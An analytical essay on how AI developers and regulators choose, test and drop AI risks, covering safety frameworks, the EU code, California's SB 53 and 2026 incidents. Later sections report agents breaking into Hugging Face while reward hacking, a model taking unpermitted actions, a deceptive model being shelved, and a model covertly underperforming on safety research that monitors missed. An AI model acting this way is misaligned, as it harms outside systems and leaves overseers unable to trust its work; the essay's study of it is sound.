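The pressure came from a small group of philosophers and researchers. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious in the near future. It urged companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their models and prepare policies. Kyle Fish, a co-author, had recently joined Anthropic as its first researcher on the subject. He had earlier helped found Eleos AI Research, the non-profit that Anthropic later asked for an outside assessment of Claude Opus 4.

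Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose, sometimes letting it opt out. It also let two copies of the model talk to each other and searched real conversations for apparent distress. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks, and the two copies often ended up talking about consciousness and gratitude. Eleos interviewed the model but warned that its answers were poor evidence, since a model learns to talk about feelings from human writing and may change its answer when the question is reworded. These tests measure choices and statements, and nobody knows how closely either reflects the model's experience, if it has any.

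Other companies were slow to follow. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released three months later, had no such section. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that August that research on AI welfare was "both premature, and frankly dangerous", because it would encourage people to believe that chatbots were conscious. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, found no mentions of AI welfare in the documents they searched from the world's 100 largest listed companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

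Model welfare is the best case for a cultural explanation of the companies' differences. It is extremely hard to measure and no rule requires companies to try, yet Anthropic assesses it and its closest competitors mostly don't. Anthropic's staff and leadership took the question seriously enough to hire someone to work on it. The company also has commercial motives, since the work attracts publicity and may help with recruiting. The work has also required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic has let some models end persistently abusive conversations, but it has not published a welfare threshold that would stop a release. Shared beliefs can therefore lead a company to measure a concern, but it remains unclear whether they could lead it to delay a profitable model.

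### Can a written policy reveal a culture?

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, one of the criteria. NVIDIA got the highest score, 75%, for describing safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and ways of building attention to risk into daily work. The researchers gave Anthropic 50%, citing its compulsory training in information security. xAI also got 50%, for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

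These scores rate what companies write about their safety practices. On a related criterion, leaders' commitment to managing risk, xAI earned another 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". The same framework scored 5% for its measures against risk, the lowest of the twelve. A low score can also mislead, because a company may hold drills without mentioning them. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, yet in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they could not check what companies do in practice. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

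Changes to a policy are more informative than its tone, because someone had to decide to make them. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack, and the final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework removed the names of three internal councils that oversaw it. The revision also replaced a numerical example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of the earlier pace, with "substantially accelerating". Neither company clearly explained these changes. They could reflect lessons learned, but they all made the companies harder to hold to account.

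The best evidence of how a company treats its safety rules comes when following them costs money. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company found early signs that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run of that kind. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September.

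OpenAI slowed down but did not halt completely, although it could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. The framework doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own agents that July. Still, a company that ignored its written rules would probably have done less.

The people who apply a framework can also change while its wording stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reading the framework would not have shown which account was right.

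### What large companies tell the public

AI developers' lists look unusual beside those of large companies in general. Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They searched annual reports, AI policies and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. These are some of the results for the largest 100:

| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
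|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |

Another 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all.

Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI themselves. Eleven of those acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, so the split is not simply between ordinary companies that worry about bias and AI developers that worry about catastrophe. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers most associated with worries about misalignment, because they weren't listed. Google DeepMind and Meta, however, have no threshold for discrimination in their safety frameworks. A developer can evidently stress one set of dangers in documents for investors and the public, and another in documents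 for safety specialists, so inferring its culture from only one kind of document would be misleading.

Ten times as many companies acknowledged discrimination as acknowledged unequal performance, a closely related harm that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in face-analysis programs. Differences in legal exposure fit this pattern well. Discrimination is illegal in many countries, and companies have managed it as a legal risk for decades, while unequal performance is less familiar as a legal category. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers sorted vague statements about "bias".

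Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe 272 AI risk experts judged a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it (the correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28). Two of the five risks that the experts thought most severe were the concentration of power among those who control AI, and races between developers that sacrifice safety. None of the 100 companies acknowledged either.

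Neither risk appears among the five AI developers' tracked categories. One practical reason is that no test of a single model can show how much power its owner has or how hard its owner is racing. But these are also the dangers for which the developers would be most to blame. We would expect companies to leave them out, based on both Mary Douglas's work on blame and ordinary self-interest.

### Size, products, founders and law

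Company size does not explain the differences between frameworks well. Microsoft and Amazon are much bigger than Anthropic and have long experience of managing risk, but each scored 18%. Large companies may even write vaguer policies, because they have more lawyers and more to lose from a broken promise.

Companies' products explain some of these choices better. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance followed reports of harm to ChatGPT users, and a company without a popular chatbot would have had fewer such reports. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, leaves out the risk that a model might act or copy itself without human control, saying that research on the subject is still immature. But OpenAI's choice on persuasion was the opposite of what its products would suggest. It stopped tracking the risk, although it has one of the most widely used chatbots in the world and so had more reason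 than most to continue.

Founders' views are hard to separate from culture because founders choose the early staff. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on AI safety for years before they started the company, and its interest in model welfare suits the people they hired. A change of leadership would be a better test of whether culture matters separately. If a company kept an unusual assessment after the people who had pushed for it left, the practice would have become part of the institution.

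The law has a more visible effect, although companies still use their own judgement. The legal framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators counts a single incident as a severe harm if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. In the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, the threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet only the first definition.

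## 2025 to 2026: governments decide which risks count

OpenAI wrote its second definition of severe harm because governments had begun to define such harms. In 2025 the European Union and California named risks that developers of the most advanced AI models should assess, while Britain and the United States told their testing institutes to focus on security. Many of the official risk categories closely resemble those in the companies' safety frameworks.

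### Europe: six risks become four

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. It gives examples of these risks but leaves the details to a code of practice. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes a working group of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups who commented on the drafts. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote them.

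DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had five. The third draft and the final version had four.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
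| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research placed under loss of human oversight | Main list, if illegal and on a large scale |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattack; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example that signatories must consider |

Some of the drafters had helped shape dangerous-capability testing. Yoshua Bengio, a chair, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023. But Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, later led the study of how little developers report about social harms, so ignorance of discrimination can't explain why the drafters left it off the main list.

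### The argument over discrimination

The drafters argued that other laws were better suited to harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, responded in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out, for example, that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, whose makers may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every car that contains one.

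The drafters also interpreted the AI Act as covering only risks that arise from unusually advanced capabilities. CDT replied that some discrimination gets worse as models grow, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act were alarmed that assessing risks to rights had become voluntary.

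The drafters' third reason shows the companies' influence most directly. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and researchers, cites an official explainer, according to which the code should make compliance easy by using a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories objected that all but one of the companies' frameworks did not meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The drafters had modelled the code on frameworks in which companies had largely left out these harms.

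Microsoft wanted an even shorter list and asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German economics ministry in April 2025, the company argued that manipulation depends on how a product uses a model, is especially hard to measure in the model alone, and is already covered by another part of the AI Act.

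The drafters had accepted much the same arguments about discrimination, yet they kept manipulation on the main list. Difficulty of measurement therefore does not explain the different outcomes well. One possible reason is that more capable models are likely to be more persuasive, whereas the tendency to discriminate is also found in weak models. But loss of control also depends on a model's tendencies, and it is on the main list. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023, so the drafters could point to a company that already set risk levels for it.

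Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure for the weaker treatment of rights. Companies did lobby, though they didn't get everything they wanted. Microsoft asked for outside evaluation to be voluntary, but the final code generally requires it.

### What a signatory must test

The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out what a company must do about each of the four named risks before it releases a model:

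1. It describes scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. It runs state-of-the-art evaluations, trying at least as hard as a likely attacker would to get dangerous help from the model.
3. It brings in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or it can't find any.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the risk with levels that it has set in advance, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable.

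The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. But each company chooses its own levels, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same result.

A company must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to public mental health. It must fully assess one of these only if it finds that the risk is systemic, which means, among other things, that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

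A company could follow the code carefully without testing whether its chatbot flatters distressed users, the failure that embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025. Hundreds of millions of people may use the chatbot, so the harm could be widespread. But older and weaker models flatter people too, so the company could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The harmful manipulation category probably wouldn't apply either, because it covers "strategic distortion" aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

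Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories get more legal certainty than companies that comply in their own way. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. The rules took effect in August 2025, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that enforcement would begin a year later. Signatories send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may not learn whether any company has treated discrimination as a systemic risk.

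### California: more than 50 people or $1 billion

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a level of capability at which a company must stop.

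SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the model contributes to it. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
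- escaped the control of its developer or user

Four invented cases show how these conditions work together.

| Case | Total harm | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives one attacker expert help with a nerve agent | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages suicidal users in separate conversations | 500 deaths | Probably not: there are many incidents, and the law doesn't list encouraging suicide |
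| Criminals use a model to cheat a million people of $2,000 each | $2 billion | Probably not: there are many incidents, and people direct the fraud |
| Employers' software unfairly rejects three million job applicants | Years of lost wages | No: there are no deaths, injuries or damage to property |

The second case could involve more than eight times as many deaths as the first. Even if a court decided that one faulty update which affected 500 people was a single incident, the case would still fall outside the definition, because the model had done none of the listed things. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths wouldn't change that.

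Other laws address these harms. Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. State and federal laws already ban discrimination in hiring, but they mostly apply after someone has made an unfair decision. Neither SB 243 nor the anti-discrimination laws require a general model developer to report test results for these harms when it releases a model.

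New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also concentrates on catastrophic harm and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Bills before Congress

Some federal lawmakers have proposed a wider list of risks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced models to take part before releasing them. The bill covers loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. It is unclear how testers would measure an unreleased model's effect on the labour market.

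Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, which would keep minors from using AI companions. As in California, the bill addresses emotional harm by regulating who may use a product. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

President Trump has tried to limit the states' role. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but Congress or the courts could override the law.

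### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. It planned to test for dangerous capabilities and for effects on society, such as biased outputs. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities became the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

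That list differs from Europe's. The EU code puts child sexual abuse material on its longer list of risks to consider, among harms to rights and society, while Britain treats it as a security problem and has assigned a team to it. How a government classifies this harm affects whether its institute treats it as a priority.

Four months later, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Abdu and Jacobs, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, 2026). The department told the centre to focus on what it called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. That September, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one test, they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times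 as often as the American models used for comparison.

The US government also gave "bias" a different official meaning. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy only politically neutral models. OpenAI published a measurement of political bias in October, and Anthropic published one in November. Both had already studied the subject, but the order gave them a commercial reason to publish. Companies had no similar new reason to publish tests for racial bias, and one of Reuel's interviewees had said that companies downplay bias in the current political climate.

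### China's question banks

China requires companies to have many generative AI services assessed before they offer them to the public. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to do this. A national version took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
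- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability (2)

A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it regularly. It needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each other risk. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 450 are about discrimination. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

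Separate question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all questions on sensitive subjects.

The 2024 standard also directed companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it did not specify a number of questions for these dangers. In this respect it is almost the reverse of the EU code, which sets detailed requirements for weapons and loss of control and leaves discrimination largely to the company's judgement.

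China's example shows that a government can make testing for discrimination routine and set a pass mark, but not that the test is good. A model might give 50 acceptable answers about age discrimination and still rank older job applicants lower. The political questions also measure obedience to the state, which many people would consider harmful in itself.

### From a company policy to a law and back

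Sheila Jasanoff's work on regulatory science suggests looking at what happens to a test once an official decision depends on it. One such test compares an AI model with a search engine. Anthropic and OpenAI both used this comparison in their 2023 policies to judge how much danger a model added.

SB 53 contains a similar comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than such an AI model. Legislators may not have copied this from the companies, since the idea is fairly obvious and a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a similar exclusion. But the companies' practices did influence the law more generally. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

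SB 53 requires developers to provide a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new release. They can put the summary in a system card, a kind of report that companies had previously published voluntarily.

Using the comparison in law changes what is at stake. When Anthropic was deciding whether to add safeguards, it could err on the side of caution. Under SB 53, a company that shows the information was available elsewhere may be able to argue that the risk isn't catastrophic in the legal sense. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across 40 journal articles, and a model collects them, corrects two errors and explains the result to a beginner. The model has helped the beginner a great deal, even though every fact was public. An experiment can measure how much better the beginner does with the model, but it can't settle whether the articles were a "substantially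 similar form" of the answer. As Jasanoff would expect, the people arguing about this will have a financial interest in the answer.

The EU code has produced a similar loop. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, is based mainly on the code's third draft and partly on the common elements of companies' existing policies. A new company that copied it would start with the same four risks.

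### Should regulators start with what companies can test?

Regulators have a good reason to borrow from companies, because if a law demands a test that nobody knows how to run, developers will produce a number that means little and officials will struggle to enforce anything. The second draft of the EU code therefore favoured risks that someone had already shown could be at least partly assessed, and for which assessment methods existed or could reasonably be developed. The code's drafters also asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, so that officials could add to it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code turns the AI Act's general requirements into concrete standards that will probably make developers' practices safer.

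The objection is that this approach can make an old gap permanent. If a company doesn't test for a harm, no established practice exists, so officials leave the harm out. The company can then cite the official list as a reason not to start testing for it. Abdu and Jacobs also argue that governments are treating evaluations like technical standards, which experts in a subject normally agree on. They think this moves authority from experts in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection to experts in AI.

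The European case supports the objection more than the defence. Researchers had measured discrimination by AI systems since at least 2018, and the drafters had said in their second draft that it could be assessed. Loss of control stayed on the list although its tests were much less established. Severity is a better reason for the difference, because losing control of a powerful AI system might be irreversible. But that is a judgement about which harms matter most, and a lack of tests doesn't settle it.

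## 2026: misbehaving agents and outside assessors

Loss of control was still mostly a forecast when the EU's drafters put it on their main list of risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

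This kind of failure, in which an agent pursues its score instead of its task, is called reward hacking, and it is one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. But this time the damage came from a test. OpenAI's evaluation exposed another company to the danger it was meant to measure.

### Turning a failure into a test

OpenAI developed its incident-derived evaluations, tests built from observed failures, in response to problems with a model made for long tasks. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry but had also taken actions its users hadn't permitted, which led the company to pause access.

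OpenAI argued that a useful test should resemble a model's real work, including its length. Its researchers found that models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember better also kept them within their limits for longer. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look at it, then retested the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the misses minor. It then restored limited access.

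Most importantly, OpenAI changed what it measured. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, and it now tries to judge a series of actions together. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut a department's spending, and the agent cancels a magazine subscription, then a little-used program, then the backup service. Each cancellation might look reasonable, but a manager who saw the whole series would stop it. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed can't judge a series, because they test a single exchange.

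OpenAI also says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it published no figures for this. It is the right thing to check, because the company's 2025 mental health test had made the problem look closer to solved than real conversations did.

### What such tests can miss

A test built from past incidents can easily miss a new kind of failure. OpenAI accepts this and says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

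OpenAI checked its safeguards partly on the same cases that had prompted them, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work on new cases. It also warned that a model may not repeat its bad behaviour when someone replays the situation, so good behaviour in a replay may just be luck.

OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model did in that time. If a model completes 1,000 sessions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would produce about 300 serious failures.

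Someone also has to recognise an incident before it can become a test. Employees will probably report an agent that publishes something without permission. They are less likely to report one that gradually makes them worse at checking its work, because nothing that happens on a single day looks like an incident. A company that relies on incident reports will therefore collect the failures its staff already recognise as failures.

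In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise the broader objection that AI developers mostly test the model, often by looking for failures they already know about. Safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, treats safety as a property of a whole system, which includes people, incentives and rules. An accident can happen even though every part works as designed.

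When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user can decide that it was a false alarm and let the model continue. The first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it. Users who tire of false alarms may start letting the model continue without checking, even though the model and the monitor are both working as intended. A test of the model alone would not reveal this problem.

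The Hugging Face break-in also happened in a setting quite different from ordinary use. Tests based on how employees use a model may be poor predictors of how hundreds of agents will behave during an evaluation.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

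Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Now a deception result had helped block the launch of a flagship model, so deception had completed the last of the five steps from a worry to a launch-blocking test.

It is less clear why OpenAI waited. It may have come to take these failures more seriously, but it was also dealing with the aftermath of the break-in, and another incident soon after a launch would have been very damaging. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so had a new model to offer customers. We would learn more about the company's culture from a decision to hold back a model when a rival was ahead and nobody was watching.

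### Staff notice what the monitors missed

While working with GPT-6 Astra on safety research, OpenAI's employees also noticed that it sometimes abandoned solutions that worked and invented obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how the company turned these observations into a measurement.

The company gave the model matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable, so a difference in the results would probably come from the framing. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

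The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The problem was that the model did the work badly without saying so. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

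OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This isn't very surprising, because a monitor that looks for forbidden actions may find nothing wrong with a weak piece of code. An ordinary coding test could easily miss it too. If 5% of the test's tasks mention safety research, and the model scores 10% on those and 16% on the rest, its overall score is 15.7% instead of 16%, a difference that would look like noise.

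The case is good evidence for taking staff's impressions seriously. In April 2025 OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but this time it built a test to find out whether the staff were right. When staff complain, a company can often measure what they are complaining about instead of simply trusting or ignoring them.

But we know about these two hunches because they turned out to be correct. Staff at OpenAI have presumably had many suspicions about models that came to nothing, and the company hasn't published a count. If 19 out of 20 suspicions are false alarms, delaying a launch for each one would be very expensive, though a quick test might still be worthwhile.

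Qualitative evidence from employees can reveal failures that the official tests miss, but mostly failures that affect employees. GPT-6 Astra did poor work for people who build AI models, know what good research code looks like, and have colleagues who can investigate. A nurse or a benefits claimant who got worse help than other users might never find out, and even if they did, they couldn't ask OpenAI to run a matched experiment.

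### The argument against trial and error

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He left after three and a half years, and in October 2026 he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

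Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of learning from systems it has released. He accepted that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But a method that finds problems by letting them happen is bound to produce failures sometimes. As models become more powerful, he argued, the failures get bigger, and eventually one may be too big to fix afterwards.

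Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, he also thought that before companies build much more capable systems, researchers should develop the science needed to ensure that a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching. He doubted that current tests could reveal what a model intends.

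OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports at least part of this reply.

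There is also a serious case for learning from deployment. Test conditions never quite match real use, so a company that only tests will miss problems. OpenAI found and fixed the long-running model's poor memory for instructions before many people had access. Nuclear power and aviation also became safer partly by learning from accidents (Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood"), which weakens Robinson's nuclear comparison.

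The disagreement is about whether a company can keep its errors small. Trial and error works well if the first failure affects only a few employees and somebody notices it quickly. The Hugging Face break-in weakens OpenAI's side of the argument, because the agents reached another company's systems while still in testing. Limiting who can use a model doesn't limit the damage if the model can get out. I think the evidence from 2026 favours Robinson on this point, at least for agents that are good at cyberattack. For a chatbot's tone or its accuracy in Portuguese, careful trial and error still seems reasonable.

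Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor or keeping a financial system stable. This is one person's recollection, and a large company may employ such people he never met. But he oversaw a dozen safety reports, so any such people seem to have had little to do with that work. The war planners Lynn Eden studied had a similar gap in their expertise.

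### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues turn complaints like Robinson's into a theory. They borrow the title's idea from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA and argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure, even if everyone follows the rules and means well. They describe four mechanisms and illustrate them with three disasters.

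| Mechanism | Main example | What they see in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*, 1986 | People who urge caution have to prove their case against people who urge speed |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger* | Good test scores and uneventful launches count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Safety staff's findings may not reach the people who decide on a launch |
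| Erosion of independent oversight | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Companies write, run and enforce their own tests |

Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small faults informally, and they couldn't work out what was happening when several occurred together. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers.

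Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. This is a sensible way to learn how a mechanism works, but they acknowledge that it can't show how often the mechanism ends in failure. To find that out, we would need to look at organisations that didn't fail.

Suppose, for example, that 100 organisations run a dangerous technology, five have a disaster, and all five had the four mechanisms. If 19 of the other 95 also had them, then 5 of the 24 organisations with the mechanisms had a disaster, or 21%, and the mechanisms are a useful warning. If 86 of the other 95 had them, the figure is 5 of 91, or 5.5%, which is hardly more than the 5% for all organisations. We can't tell from three disasters which case is closer to reality.

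They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They treat this as support, but it could weaken their argument. Airlines carry vast numbers of people safely, so if these dynamics are common in aviation, they can't be enough to cause a disaster.

The fourth mechanism fits AI companies least well. Their oversight could not have eroded much, because they began with almost none, and they now face more than they did in 2023. Drift of any kind also requires a fixed standard to depart from. NASA had one, since its design allowed no erosion of the seals, but AI companies have had few.

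Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof" and suggest a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning would change its safety policy when it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen the policy when it comes under competitive pressure. The record so far is mixed. xAI's removal of its capability thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded one of them looks like drift, while OpenAI's new tests for long-running agents, which followed real failures, look like learning. But companies now release models so often that many policy changes will follow both a safety finding and a rival's launch, and timing alone won't show whether a company is learning or drifting.

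### Assessors inside the companies

Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who can publish their own findings and don't depend on a developer for access or money. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted part of this idea by letting outsiders work inside the company. They described their arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI).

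| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

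Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Inside access can help an assessor find out why a system card doesn't mention a harm. The right to publish matters just as much, because an assessor who could report only to management would be in much the same position as NASA's internal safety staff.

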